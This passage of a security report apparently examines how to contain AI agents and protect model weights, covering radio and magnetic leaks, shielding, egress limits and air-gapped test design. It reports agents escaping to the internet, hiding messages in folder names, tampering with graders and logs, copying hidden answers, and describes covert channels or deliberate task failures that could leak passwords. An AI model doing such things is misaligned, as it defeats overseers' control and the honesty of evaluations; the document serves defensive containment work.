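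One reason to consider these channels a distraction is that none of the disclosed attacks on isolated networks used them. The attackers had a simpler option in the USB drive. Someone who can place a sensor within a metre of a guarded server has already got past the guards, and could probably do more with a disk or a cooperative employee. Nearly all of these channels are also far too slow to carry a large model's weights.

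That argument is strongest for the magnetic, thermal and USB channels, which need a receiver inside the protected area. It is weaker for radio, because a listener 14 metres from an unshielded computer might be in a neighbouring office or on the street. The risk is therefore greater for an unshielded laboratory in a shared building than for one in the middle of a guarded site.

For most laboratories, open ports and unsupervised staff should come first, since both have led to real failures. Keeping phones, watches and connected machines out of the room is still worth doing early, because it costs little and removes the receivers most likely to be there already, whichever medium an agent might use. AI companies are well placed to investigate the unanswered question about racks, because they own the equipment and could measure what it emits under a normal load.

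## What shielding, filtering and distance stop

Most of the computers in those experiments had no protection beyond their own cases. A laboratory can make the same signals much harder to receive with distance, metal shielding, filters or added noise. None of these stops a leak completely, but a single formula gives the maximum amount of data the remaining signal can carry.

### The limit on a leaking signal

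The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which a signal can carry information reliably through random noise, however clever the coding:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency range the signal can use. S is the signal's power at the receiver, N is the noise power in the same frequency range, and log₂ is the logarithm to base 2. Engineers usually give ratios such as S/N in decibels (dB), a scale on which every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, so 60 dB is a factor of a million.

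*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example in which a signal could use a band 1 GHz wide and the defender wants to hold it to 1 kbit/s. The ratio of capacity to bandwidth (C/B) is then one millionth, so the signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) can be at most 2^0.000001 − 1, or about 0.0000007. The signal therefore has to be about 62 dB below the noise. For comparison, the survey cites tests in which some enclosures designed to meet the NSA 94-106 specification weakened radio signals by about 100 dB at frequencies from 100 MHz to 10 GHz.

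The 62 dB figure compares the signal with the noise at the receiver, while the 100 dB figure compares the signal's strength with and without the enclosure. A 100 dB enclosure meets the target only if the signal would otherwise arrive no more than 38 dB above the noise, a ratio of about 6,300 to 1. A stronger transmitter or a closer antenna would require more shielding.

Even when the defender meets the target, an agent sending at 1 kbit/s can leak a 128-bit password in about an eighth of a second. Shielding of this quality can keep a large model's weights inside but can't by itself block every message. The formula also assumes an ideal receiver outside. Real receivers do worse, and if there is no receiver, the agent gets nothing out at any signal strength.

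### What each measure weakens and what it leaves

Distance lowers S. In open air, a radio signal loses about 6 dB each time the distance doubles, so moving the nearest possible listener from 10 metres to 320 weakens the signal by about 30 dB. Walls weaken it further, and magnetic fields fade faster than radio signals. Distance does little to weaken signals that travel along cables and pipes, and it gives no protection against a device already inside the boundary. US rules use the term "inspectable space" for the area around the equipment where eavesdropping is impractical or where the owner has the authority to find and remove an eavesdropper. Guards can check that area on foot, and a technician can measure what reaches its edge. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec*, the US intelligence community's specification for secure rooms, also tells officials to identify who else occupies the building and its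 neighbours.

Distance can partly substitute for equipment that emits less. NATO's standard for emanations, SDIP-27, has three levels, which assume a listener roughly 1, 20 or 100 metres away. UKAS (2026), the British accreditation body, lists a laboratory in Gloucester that tests computers, monitors, printers and scanners to all three levels, but its entry does not mention racks of AI servers.

A metal enclosure can lower S by far more than distance usually does. According to MIRI's survey, a radio wave at 800 MHz, the frequency of one of the BitJabber tests, loses about 9 dB for every 7 micrometres of mild steel. At that rate, a sheet 1 mm thick would weaken the wave by more than 1,000 dB. Real enclosures achieve around 100 dB at best because waves escape through door seams, vents and cable entries. Metal panels also block nearly all airborne ultrasound. An enclosure doesn't stop slowly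 changing magnetic fields or anything that travels out along a wire. An inspector can test an enclosure by turning on a transmitter inside and measuring the leakage outside.

Power-line filters narrow the bandwidth, B. They let the mains supply through, at 50 or 60 Hz, and block faster variations in the current. But a filter that cut off just above the mains frequency would waste a lot of power, so commercial models also let through frequencies into the kilohertz range. MIRI calculates that 10 kHz of bandwidth could carry 10 kbit/s per cable if the signal were as strong as the noise, and about 67 kbit/s if it were 20 dB stronger. An eight-rack unit has 64 cables, so the total could reach 4.3 Mbit/s at the higher rate. This is a ceiling for purpose-built transmitters, whereas PowerHammer, which used only software, reached 1 kbit/s without a filter. A technician can check a filter by feeding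 a test signal into one side and measuring what comes out of the other. However, the limits that manufacturers test against are classified, so a private laboratory may have to rely on the manufacturer's word that a filter meets them.

Adding noise lowers the maximum data rate, and it helps most when the signal is already weak. Making the noise ten times stronger cuts the rate by only a third if the signal arrives 30 dB above the noise, but to a tenth if it arrives 20 dB below. Noise therefore works best together with an enclosure, which also keeps the noise from disturbing radios outside and may ease the legal problems with jamming. The noise has to be unpredictable, because a listener who knew its pattern could subtract it. The defender can test the noise with a receiver placed where an eavesdropper's might be.

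Monitoring for stray signals forces a sender who wants to stay hidden to use less power. The defender can combine monitoring with jamming noise, either by pausing the jammer briefly while the sensor listens or by having the sensor subtract noise whose pattern only the defender knows. MIRI cites a demonstration on ordinary radios in which subtraction removed 39 dB of noise. A signal can still hide among the servers' own emissions, particularly because they change with the workload. Staff can test a monitor by playing a faint known signal inside the enclosure and seeing whether it raises an alarm.

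Bans on phones and wireless devices remove receivers, so they work even against signals that get through metal. They also remove the ordinary radio links through which an isolated computer could reach a network. They don't affect a receiver outside the room or one that somebody has deliberately hidden. A radio detector finds devices that are transmitting but misses a watch that only records, so searches at the door matter more than detectors. Secure government rooms can also contain portable electronics. NCSC's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020), an earlier version of the US specification, has a chapter on them that covers approved uses as well as prohibitions.

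### Why slow magnetic fields are an exception

Metal stops fast-changing fields much better than slow ones. The survey cites measurements in which the field passing through a centimetre of copper was steady up to about 200 Hz and had vanished by 100 kHz. This explains how MagWhisper could send data out of a Faraday cage.

A field that changes slowly enough to pass through the metal can carry little data, because its usable bandwidth is so small. With a bandwidth of 200 Hz and a signal 20 dB above the noise, the limit is about 1,300 bit/s. Making the signal a hundred times more powerful would only double that limit. Published rates are much lower. Coils built for the purpose sent 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminium.

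MIRI's survey sets magnetic channels aside because they are too slow for its purposes. A laboratory containing an agent can't quite ignore them, because even the 41 bit/s that MagWhisper kept after error correction would carry a password in about three seconds. Special magnetic alloys weaken slowly changing magnetic fields better than copper or aluminium, but keeping people and their devices a few metres away is simpler.

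### A defence designed for a hostile owner

MIRI's survey addresses a problem from arms control. If governments agree to limit how they use AI chips, inspectors could check compliance by monitoring a data centre's network cables, but the monitors are useless if data can get around them. The survey examines whether defenders can close off the other routes when the data centre's owner is an adversary with the resources of a state and hardware hidden inside the servers.

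Two assumptions make the proposed defence feasible. One is that the owner can't risk being caught even once, so every added layer of detection deters them. The other is that a leak of a few kilobits per second is acceptable, since that is too slow for the joint training runs the inspectors want to detect. At 5 kbit/s, moving a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years.

The example design surrounds eight racks of Nvidia servers with a sheet-metal enclosure. Cables, cooling water and air pass through conduits with at least two right-angled bends. Jammers point at the racks, with monitoring antennas behind them, and metal sheets separate each rack from the next. Other parts of the design address hidden hardware:

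- Vibrations can carry data through solid metal at high rates, 17 Mbit/s through about 6 cm of steel in one experiment, so the racks stand apart on vibration-absorbing mounts.
- Cooling water can carry both sound and electrical signals, so it falls through open air in a plastic tank, which breaks the column of water.
- Light in a permitted fibre could carry a second, hidden signal. Equipment that the inspectors control therefore converts the light to an electrical signal at the boundary and then back to light.
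- A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if anybody drills up from below.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost between $35,000 and $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks themselves. The estimate assumes mass production for data centres worldwide. A single laboratory would probably pay more, because power filters are probably the largest item and manufacturers now make them mostly by hand to order. The estimate leaves out guards and inspections.

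Inspections could cost far more than the parts. If a share p of the racks contains hidden hardware and inspectors take apart n racks at random, the chance of finding at least one that contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, assuming they never miss any. Taking apart ten racks would give them about a 65% chance if 10% of the racks contained hidden hardware, but only about a 10% chance if 1% did. At $4 million a rack, destroying ten would cost $40 million. The survey leaves open whether destructive inspection favours the inspectors or the owner.

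The design came from three weeks of research, and nobody has built it. MIRI recommends building a prototype and having a team try to defeat it before anyone relies on the design. The physics behind the enclosures and filters is well established, so the main doubts are about cost, construction and whether inspectors would find well-hidden hardware.

### When the adversary is only software

An agent under test can use only the parts already in the machine. It can't attach a transducer to a rack or hide a fibre in a wall. For a hurried deployment, the survey recommends starting with the routes that need no hidden hardware, chiefly radio emissions from ordinary components and signals on power lines. A laboratory that trusts its equipment and staff can therefore deal with most of the problem with an enclosure and power filters, and doesn't need the glass plates, the water tank or the destroyed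 racks.

Containing an agent requires a much stricter limit on leaks. A few kilobits per second hardly matter to an inspector looking for secret training runs, but they are enough for an agent to pass on a password or a set of instructions. A laboratory that wants to block short messages has to rely on there being no receiver within range, so guarded space and the ban on devices matter more than in MIRI's design.

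Deterrence is also weaker against an agent. A government that cheats on a treaty has a lot to lose if it is caught, but an agent may not, so an alarm contains the agent only if somebody acts on it quickly.

If a supplier or a spy has altered the equipment, the laboratory faces a human adversary as well as the software. A laboratory that can't rule this out needs much of the design intended for cases where the owner is hostile, including some of the inspections.

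### Openings, wear and missing tests

The 100 dB figure is a poor guide to how an enclosure full of AI servers would perform. The servers need heavy power cables, a lot of cooling and many optical fibres, all of which require openings in the enclosure. MIRI concedes that these openings would need complex handling to reach 100 dB, so it proposes a cheaper enclosure with jamming as a backup. Engineers can protect some openings well. A honeycomb of narrow metal tubes lets air through but blocks radio waves that are too long to fit, and a glass fibre doesn't conduct electricity. Power cables are harder, because a wire that passes through the wall without a good filter can pick up signals inside and radiate them outside.

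Enclosures also get worse with use. Door contacts bend and corrode, technicians leave panels loose after maintenance, and people drill holes for new cables. A good test result at installation is therefore weak evidence of how well the enclosure shields a year later, especially in a laboratory that changes its hardware often. Repeating the transmitter test after each major change would catch most of these faults.

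No published test appears to have measured an enclosure around a full set of working AI racks, and measurements of the racks' own emissions are also missing. To calculate S/N, a company would need to know both the strength of the signal inside the enclosure and the loss through its walls.

### What ICD 705 and the SL5 draft require

Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) governs sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), the rooms where US agencies and their contractors handle the most sensitive intelligence. Under the specification, a government specialist, the Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, reviews the plans and decides which countermeasures the room needs. The specialist orders radio shielding only if the room processes information electronically and its signals are too strong at the edge of the inspectable space. *Modernizing the Secure Area* (Fisher, 2026)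 describes a properly built SCIF as "immune to even the most sophisticated eavesdropping techniques", but the protection the rules require depends on this review.

The same specialist advises on doors, windows and metal pipes, which may need grounding or a non-conducting section. Electrical supplies should enter at one point, and services for other parts of the building should not run through the room without approval. The construction chapters do not specify how much the walls must weaken a signal. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that ordinary construction methods do not reach NSA 94-106 performance. A room can therefore comply fully with ICD 705 and still weaken signals by far less than 100 dB.

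Sources disagree on whether the rules have become stricter. *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025) describes a new version that requires shielding in walls, ceilings and doors and adds power-line filters and shielded cables. Fisher reports that existing rooms must meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. But Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the compliance plans tied to that date, that the older version 1.5.1 remains in force, and that a revision is still pending. Cushman & Wakefield's account is more plausible, because ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that contractors were still waiting for a revised standard in March 2026.

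In November 2022 the US Defense Intelligence Agency ordered shielding for every SCIF and withdrew the order four days later, according to Chance in *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says*. Chance, whose company helps build SCIFs, also complains that the specialists' advice varies from project to project.

Some practitioners object to uniform shielding rules. Spangler and Adler, in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities*, argue that ICD 705 calls for a judgement of the risk at each site, but that agencies apply it as a checklist, which can protect some rooms too much and others too little. A contractors' representative similarly warned at the March meeting that a new government tool for assessing TEMPEST risk tended to rate every case as high. The objection is a strong one for AI laboratories, because a guarded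 site needs much less shielding than a shared building. However, a site-by-site judgement depends on measurements, and none are available for AI racks.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues is more prescriptive. It requires radio shielding and dedicated power conditioning for every "Red Zone", an area that may hold protected information. It bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones there, and all equipment must use cables and have its radios removed or disabled. Removing the radios is safer than disabling them, for the same reason as with USB ports. Windows are allowed only where safety codes require them, and they must stay shut and block radio and light. Racks that handle the weights of the most sensitive models need enclosures that meet NSA 94-106.

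The draft does not settle whether those racks need the full NSA specification or a reduced one, or how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several zones share. A company's own security chief would certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure how much assurance that gives.

The strictest shielding in the draft protects the weights. AI models run experiments elsewhere in the Red Zones, on machines without direct access to the weights. An agent's commands would therefore run inside a shielded room but not necessarily inside a shielded rack. A laboratory that adopted the draft to contain an agent would have to decide whether to extend the rack enclosures to the sandbox.

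## How limited bandwidth constrains what can get out

Even a well-shielded computer may leak some data. Whether the leak rate matters depends on how much data has to get out. For example, a channel that would take centuries to carry a model's weights can carry a password in about a minute.

### How long raw weights would take

The time needed to send something is its size divided by the rate:

time = size / rate

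A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 gigabytes, or 560 gigabits, at one byte per parameter. Sending it at 1 kbit/s would take 560 million seconds, or about 18 years. The table gives the transfer times for this model, for one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes), and for Kimi K3, a very large model that anyone can download and that takes up 1.4 terabytes.

| Rate | Where the rate comes from | 70 gigabytes | 1 terabyte | 1.4 terabytes |
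|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bit/s | Magnetic signal from a computer in a Faraday cage | 444 years | 6,300 years | 8,900 years |
| 1 kbit/s | Radio over about 3 metres | 18 years | 250 years | 350 years |
| 5 kbit/s | Leak that MIRI's design would tolerate | 3.5 years | 51 years | 71 years |
| 100 kbit/s | Radio through a concrete wall | 65 days | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |

These are the shortest possible times at each rate, because they assume the channel runs continuously without errors and a receiver stays in place throughout. To collect 1.4 terabytes at 100 kbit/s, someone would have to keep an antenna on the other side of the wall for three and a half years, and the model would be badly out of date by then.

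Companies that keep their weights secret rarely publish how large their models are, so the best evidence comes from models that anyone can download. The largest known one in mid-2026 was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, or about 1.4 terabytes. In Moonshot's own comparison, it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of web research and trailed both on a test of software engineering. Models of different sizes can perform alike, so Kimi K3 is only a rough guide to the size of closed models, but it does suggest that 70 billion parameters is small for a frontier model today.

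New techniques could shorten these times a great deal. Another 75-fold improvement like BitJabber's would cut three and a half years to about 17 days. A metal enclosure is safer to rely on than the slowness of known channels, because it weakens radio signals whatever technique produces them.

### Why a carried drive is a greater danger to weights

Someone who carries a one-terabyte drive out of a building in ten minutes moves data at about 13 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), more than 130,000 times the rate of the radio channel through concrete. Even with an hour added for copying files onto the drive, the average would be about 1.9 Gbit/s.

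MIRI gives rates for sound, vibration and signals in wiring, but none for physical access. Instead, it counts a flash drive smuggled in and out as a breach. An enclosure that holds radio leaks to 1 kbit/s does not stop an employee from carrying out the weights on a drive, so a laboratory that wants to protect them should deal with removable media, and the people who handle them, before it spends much on reducing emanations.

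The size of the weights still makes them harder to steal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, interviewed or consulted 21 security experts about protecting data centres. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, nobody can memorise terabytes of weights or pass them on by word of mouth, as they could with an algorithm or an idea. A thief needs either a device, which guards can search for, or a fast connection, which the laboratory can limit.

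### Egress limits

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a system per unit of time. To protect a model's weights, the limit has to be low enough that the laboratory has time to notice a theft and stop it before all the weights have left. If the weights have size S and the laboratory needs time T to do this, the limit has to be lower than S/T.

Past responses have been slow enough to make this requirement demanding. At OpenAI, 54 days passed between the agents' first internet access through Artifactory and the alert that ended the tests. A laboratory that took as long would need to cap bandwidth below 2.4 Mbit/s to keep a 1.4-terabyte model inside. Google learned of Ding's appearance in Beijing about 19 months after the first upload. That delay would require a cap below about 220 kbit/s.

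When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced preliminary egress limits, which restrict the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the model's weights. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that such limits "leverage model weight size to create a security advantage". The company's security systems can block traffic if they detect unusual bandwidth use.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company regarded its bandwidth limits as more experimental than the other main measures it introduced. It expected to lower the rates until a thief could hardly remove the weights undetected, even after breaking into much of the company's network. Staff also had to find out what data was leaving and how, which improved the company's ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic designed this level of security to protect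 against criminals, corporate spies and insiders without access to the machines that process weights, but not against state attackers who specifically target the company or insiders who have that access.

Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, and that egress limits were a step in that direction. In a May 2026 update to its published safety roadmap, it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. But by October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it had not focused on corresponding physical security, and it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". The public roadmap doesn't mention egress limits, and Anthropic redacts parts of it to avoid helping attackers, so outsiders can't tell how low the limits are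 now.

A cap on the data transfer rate works well alongside controls on where data can go. In February 2026, Anthropic listed technical controls that prevent anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter. It also required a second employee to approve requests for access to weights.

The SL5 draft goes further than Anthropic's published measures. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to cap the rate at which all data leaves a "Weight Enclave", the inner zone for machines with direct access to the most sensitive models. Such a cap would limit the loss even if every attempt to get data out went undetected. Each company would set its own rate, based on the size of its models and the attackers it expects. The draft also calls for companies to monitor traffic for unusual patterns and hidden data, but the cap has to hold even if the monitoring fails.

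Data too large to send under the bandwidth cap has to be carried on encrypted drives. This could make it impractical to train one model at several sites, because the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data frequently. It also means that staff will routinely carry large files out of the enclave, which is the fastest way for weights to leave. Encryption protects the data on a lost or stolen drive, but not from someone who also has the key, so it is especially important that two people approve these transfers.

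### When a service sends out as much as its model weighs

Thiergart and colleagues say their cap assumes that the models are "substantially larger than required outputs" crossing the boundary. They call for alternative controls if a company's outputs are too large for this to hold, but don't specify any.

The assumption fits the paper's main example, a laboratory that uses its models mostly for its own research, and it fits an isolated test even better. Claude Mythos Preview could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on SandboxEscapeBench. At about four characters per token, that is about 400 megabytes of text, roughly 1/3,500 the size of a 1.4-terabyte model.

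A popular chatbot is a harder case. A billion replies a day, each a thousand characters long, add up to a terabyte, about the size of a large model. The bandwidth cap would have to allow an average of 93 Mbit/s, and more at busy times, which is nearly 40 times the 2.4 Mbit/s that would be safe with a 54-day response time. An intruder who took over the entire connection could copy out 1.4 terabytes in less than a day and a half.

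Users would complain long before then, because their answers would have stopped. If monitoring could ensure that at least 99% of the traffic was genuine answers, the same theft would take about 140 days. For a busy service, checking the traffic therefore adds more protection than the cap alone. Anthropic has built a prototype of one such check, which it calls inference verification. It works on models in live use and checks that their output comes from a particular set of weights.

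MIRI describes the bandwidth a cluster needs to serve customers as surprisingly low, at less than 10 Gbit/s. That is low for inspectors who want to monitor the traffic, but even at 1 Gbit/s, a 1.4-terabyte model could be copied out in about three hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping the systems that exchange the most data inside the enclave and sending out only results. This lets a company set a lower bandwidth cap, but it still has to send customers their answers.

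A bandwidth cap also has to cover every route out, not just the main network. IAPS warns of theft through the management network, which administrators use to control the machines, and through covert channels.

### Why a cap cannot stop a short secret

At 1 bit/s, the rate ODINI achieved over a metre, sending out a password takes about a minute and sending out a 4096-bit encryption key takes a little over an hour. Any egress limit that leaves a service usable allows a far higher rate.

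The US government had to decide how much leakage of this kind it would accept when people with different clearances began to share computers. The Department of Defense (1985) gave its answer in the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, which became known as the Orange Book because of its cover. The guidance on covert channels contains three thresholds:

- **Above 100 bit/s**, a channel's rate counts as high. Many computer terminals of the time ran at about this speed, and the department thought it inappropriate to call a computer secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally displayed it.
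- **Below 1 bit/s**, a channel is acceptable in most settings. Many slow channels were so deeply built into computers that removing them would have cost too much.
- **Above one bit in ten seconds**, the system should be able to record use of the channel wherever possible, so that administrators can detect a serious leak and deal with it.

The department accepted some leakage because slowing a covert channel often slows the computer for legitimate users too, a drawback Lampson had also recognised. Developers who wanted one of the higher security ratings had to search their systems for covert channels and measure or estimate the maximum rate of each one.

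These thresholds don't depend on the size of the secret. A channel just under 1 bit/s would be acceptable in most settings, even though it could carry the password and the key in little more than an hour. At 100 bit/s, a channel would count as high-bandwidth but would need about 3,500 years to carry 1.4 terabytes. A laboratory would do better to start with what it wants to protect and work out which rates are fast enough to leak it.

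The Orange Book also dealt with programs that shared a computer, where the receiving program was already in place. With an air gap, somebody has to put a receiver within range, which makes a slow channel less dangerous than its rate suggests. But the Orange Book's advice to record what the channels carry is harder to follow. An operating system can log one program's use of a file that another program reads, but it doesn't log the radio waves or magnetic fields that the computer gives off.

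### The hardware that a copied model needs

Weights are useless until somebody loads them onto suitable machines. Kimi K3 needs about 1.4 terabytes of memory for its weights alone, which rules out home computers. Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company, says Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for serving the model to customers.

One server may be enough to run Moonshot AI's model for a few users. Thunder Compute says no single machine can hold the model, but the copy of the model card on Dell's section of Hugging Face lists a compatible server, the XE9780 with Nvidia B300 chips. Its eight chips have more than two terabytes of memory in total.

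This requirement does little to stop a state or a large company, which can buy such servers or already has them. IAPS warns that adversaries can easily deploy stolen weights. An agent acting alone would be in a weaker position, because it would have to take control of outside machines with enough memory and keep control without the owner noticing. OpenAI's agents did gain administrator-level access to a cluster at Hugging Face, so a laboratory can't assume that an agent would be unable to get suitable machines. But the owner is more likely to notice a large model running on expensive chips than a stolen password, and can switch the machines off.

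An agent also couldn't use a slow channel to run partly on the laboratory's machines and partly on others outside. MIRI considers rates of a few kilobits per second "borderline useless" for secretly running a model across several locations, so the whole model would have to get out before it could run elsewhere.

The hardware requirement will matter less if the memory in a typical server grows faster than the models do. A laboratory testing a smaller model already has less protection, because the weights take less time to send and more machines can run them.

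### Weights, messages and actions

Limited bandwidth is a strong defence for the first aim of containment, keeping the weights inside. Behind an air gap, the channels researchers have created with software alone would need more than a year to carry a model the size of Kimi K3, even with a receiver permanently in place. Transmitters hidden in the equipment could be far faster. In one experiment that MIRI cites, vibrations carried 17 Mbit/s through steel, fast enough to move the model in about a week. If the laboratory can trust its equipment, the main danger is someone carrying the weights out on a drive, followed by a cable that nobody knew about. If the weights also serve the public over a network, protection depends much more on how quickly the company can spot a theft.

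Limiting bandwidth does very little for the second aim, keeping every message inside. Slowing a leak from 1,000 bit/s to 1 bit/s means the weights take a thousand times longer to steal, but a password still gets out in about a minute. To stop short messages, a laboratory has to make sure no receiver is within range and control what its staff carry or send out.

The third aim, preventing the agent from acting on outside systems, depends on whether the agent has a two-way connection, and the speed of the connection hardly matters. In the incidents covered by Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), models without their usual cyber safeguards acted on real systems over the internet. The commands for such actions are short text, so a cap on outgoing data designed to keep weights inside would probably have let them through. Nor would the cap have limited the private code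 that OpenAI's agents downloaded from Hugging Face, because that data was coming in. An air gap removes the connection. A slow one-way signal doesn't restore it, so the agent could affect outside systems only if someone who received the signal chose to act on it.

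## Running a useful test behind an air gap

A room that nothing enters or leaves would hold an agent securely, but nobody could run a test in it. The model's weights, the tasks and the software have to go in, the results have to come out, and staff, tools and spare parts go both ways. Each crossing is a deliberate exception to the air gap, and the laboratory has to decide how to control it.

Suppose a laboratory wants to test how well a new model can exploit software flaws. The model takes up 1.4 terabytes, as Kimi K3 does, and the test has 898 tasks, as ExploitGym does. The agent may use up to 100 million tokens per task, as Claude Mythos Preview could, so a full record of one attempt could take up about 400 megabytes.

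### Loading the model, the software and the tasks

Staff copy the encrypted weights onto a drive, carry it into the room and load the model onto a server. The drive then stays inside for good, and somebody has to check that it does. The laboratory could instead send the weights through a data diode, which lets data travel only into the room. Somebody then has to check that the diode is the room's only data connection to the outside. Because the diode can't return a confirmation, somebody inside also has to verify that the files arrived intact.

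**Loading the software.** OpenAI let agents fetch packages during a run so that each would have a usable computer. Behind an air gap, the laboratory has to load the packages beforehand, perhaps by copying an entire public collection. This removes the gateway that OpenAI's agents exploited. But testers have to judge what to load, and AISI has warned that they can hardly predict which tools a model will need. A missing file can make a task impossible, and OpenAI's agents first started probing because of impossible tasks. A rehearsal with a weaker model would reveal many of the missing files and tools before testers run the dangerous model.

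Under the SL5 draft, all outside data, including the test's tasks, first arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there scans for content designed to manipulate AI models, such as poisoned training data or attempts to override a model's rules. Data that passes may go in. People review all or a sample of what the software flags or can't classify. The transfer equipment has to enforce this order so that nobody in a hurry can skip the screening, as staff at the Japanese army headquarters skipped their virus checks.

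A staging area of this kind guarantees that every file is screened, but not that the screening works. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection an open research problem and consider the best current methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers. They want laboratories to record which software version screened each file, so that the laboratories can screen it again when detection improves.

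Automatic screening works poorly for cyber tests because the tasks deliberately contain vulnerable software, and possibly attack code, so a good scanner would flag many of them. The laboratory can at least confirm that each file is identical to the one the task's designers supplied, which shows where it came from but not that it is harmless.

### During the run

Before the agent starts, the laboratory should check that the gap exists. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends placing software inside the protected system that tries to copy itself and contact a computer on the internet. If it reaches one, the system has a connection that nobody knew about. This check would probably have revealed the open connections in Anthropic's tests. It finds only the paths the software tries, so the report also recommends having a team of people look for others.

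Runs should not share any service that they can write to. After the crash in July, OpenAI restricted the requests that agents could send to Artifactory. Within days, according to OpenAI, agents were writing messages in the names of folders instead of inside files. Giving each run its own copy of the packages, and deleting the copy afterwards, isolates runs better than filtering a shared service. Separate copies close that route, but runs on the same hardware might still affect each other through the load they create, as Lampson described. To avoid this, the laboratory could run the tasks one at a time on a freshly wiped machine, but if each took five hours, 898 tasks would take about six months.

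An air gap also puts the answers closer to the agent if the laboratory grades the test inside the room, because the grading software and answer key have to be there too. OpenAI found that models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader by altering their outputs or message logs, or by putting malicious code into the grader's container. None of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of the models' actions changed the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors saw. In one training task, an agent broke into the place that held a hidden reference program and copied it into its answer.

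The grader and the answers therefore belong on a separate machine inside the boundary. A data diode can carry the agent's output to that machine and block anything from coming back. RAND similarly proposes sending monitoring logs through a diode to a second network that is otherwise air-gapped. An agent that took over its own machine could then add false entries to the logs but couldn't change earlier ones. Neither diode carries data out of the laboratory.

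A laboratory that uses another AI model to monitor the agent's reasoning has to run that model behind the air gap too, and the model's warnings have to reach someone. Staff can stay on site throughout the run, but this is expensive for long tasks. Alternatively, a one-way line can carry a simple alarm signal out, but the laboratory then has to count that line as a crossing of the air gap.

### Getting the results out

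The amount of data that leaves the isolated network depends on how detailed the reported results are. The complete records of the 898 attempts could total 359 gigabytes. Under RAND's strictest level, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave an isolated network, counting every form of communication, so exporting the records would take more than seven months. A list of passes and failures takes only 898 bits, and the total number of tasks solved takes just under 10 bits.

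A fixed format sets a firm upper limit on how much information can leave, as it did for the bill in Lampson's scheme. The agent can still influence the content by deliberately failing tasks. A list of 898 bits could hold seven 128-bit passwords. Separate runs would have to coordinate to send a message this way, and somebody outside would have to know what to look for, so the risk seems remote. A laboratory that wants to rule it out can release only the total or a broad grade.

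The format also leaves out information a tester may need. Most of OpenAI's agents already had the correct answer by cheating, and a score alone would have made that look like skill. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing what leaves the inner zone by combining results or removing the model's reasoning from its answers. In a safety test, that reasoning is some of the best evidence, so somebody has to study it inside the zone before discarding it.

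RAND's strictest level requires several people to review and approve anything that leaves, including paper, and such transfers are meant to be rare. If the laboratory enforces the rule, no one can release a file alone. Reviewers can check a short table properly, but a record of 100 million tokens is about 75 million words, which would take one person 5,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. For long records, reviewers would need help from another AI model, which should also run inside the air gap because the agent's text might influence it.

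RAND recommends that approved data leave encrypted, on a medium that is easy to destroy and holds at most a hundredth as much data as the weights, such as an optical disc. For the model in this example the limit would be 14 gigabytes, so an ordinary DVD would qualify. A thief would need about 300 DVDs to carry out the whole model, which guards would have a good chance of noticing, but a single disc could still hold a great many passwords.

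### Repairs, staff and used equipment

**Parts and people move both in and out.** *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that hardware fails daily, and sometimes hourly, in the largest AI data centres. A laboratory running one test on a few servers would have far fewer failures, but it would still have to decide what to do with a broken disk, because returning it to the manufacturer would also release whatever is stored on it.

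Wiping a disk is cheaper than destroying it, but wiping works only if the software reaches everything, and altered firmware can survive it. Destroying the disk doesn't depend on the wiping software, provided somebody witnesses the destruction and keeps a count of the disks. The same applies to the drives that brought in the weights and packages.

RAND would forbid connecting outside equipment to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault, so a visiting engineer could not plug in a laptop. The laboratory needs its own diagnostic tools, which never leave, and has to accept that some faults will stop the test for days. RAND also calls for frequent inspections, perhaps weekly, for drill holes, replaced cables and unauthorised devices.

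None of these measures affects what staff carry out in their heads, so the laboratory still needs two-person rules and separate roles.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's levels describe which attackers a system could probably stop from stealing model weights. Level 1 covers only the most trivial attackers, and level 2 adds most professional hackers who aren't specifically targeting the company. Level 3 adds criminal groups and insiders, level 4 adds the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and level 5 adds the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

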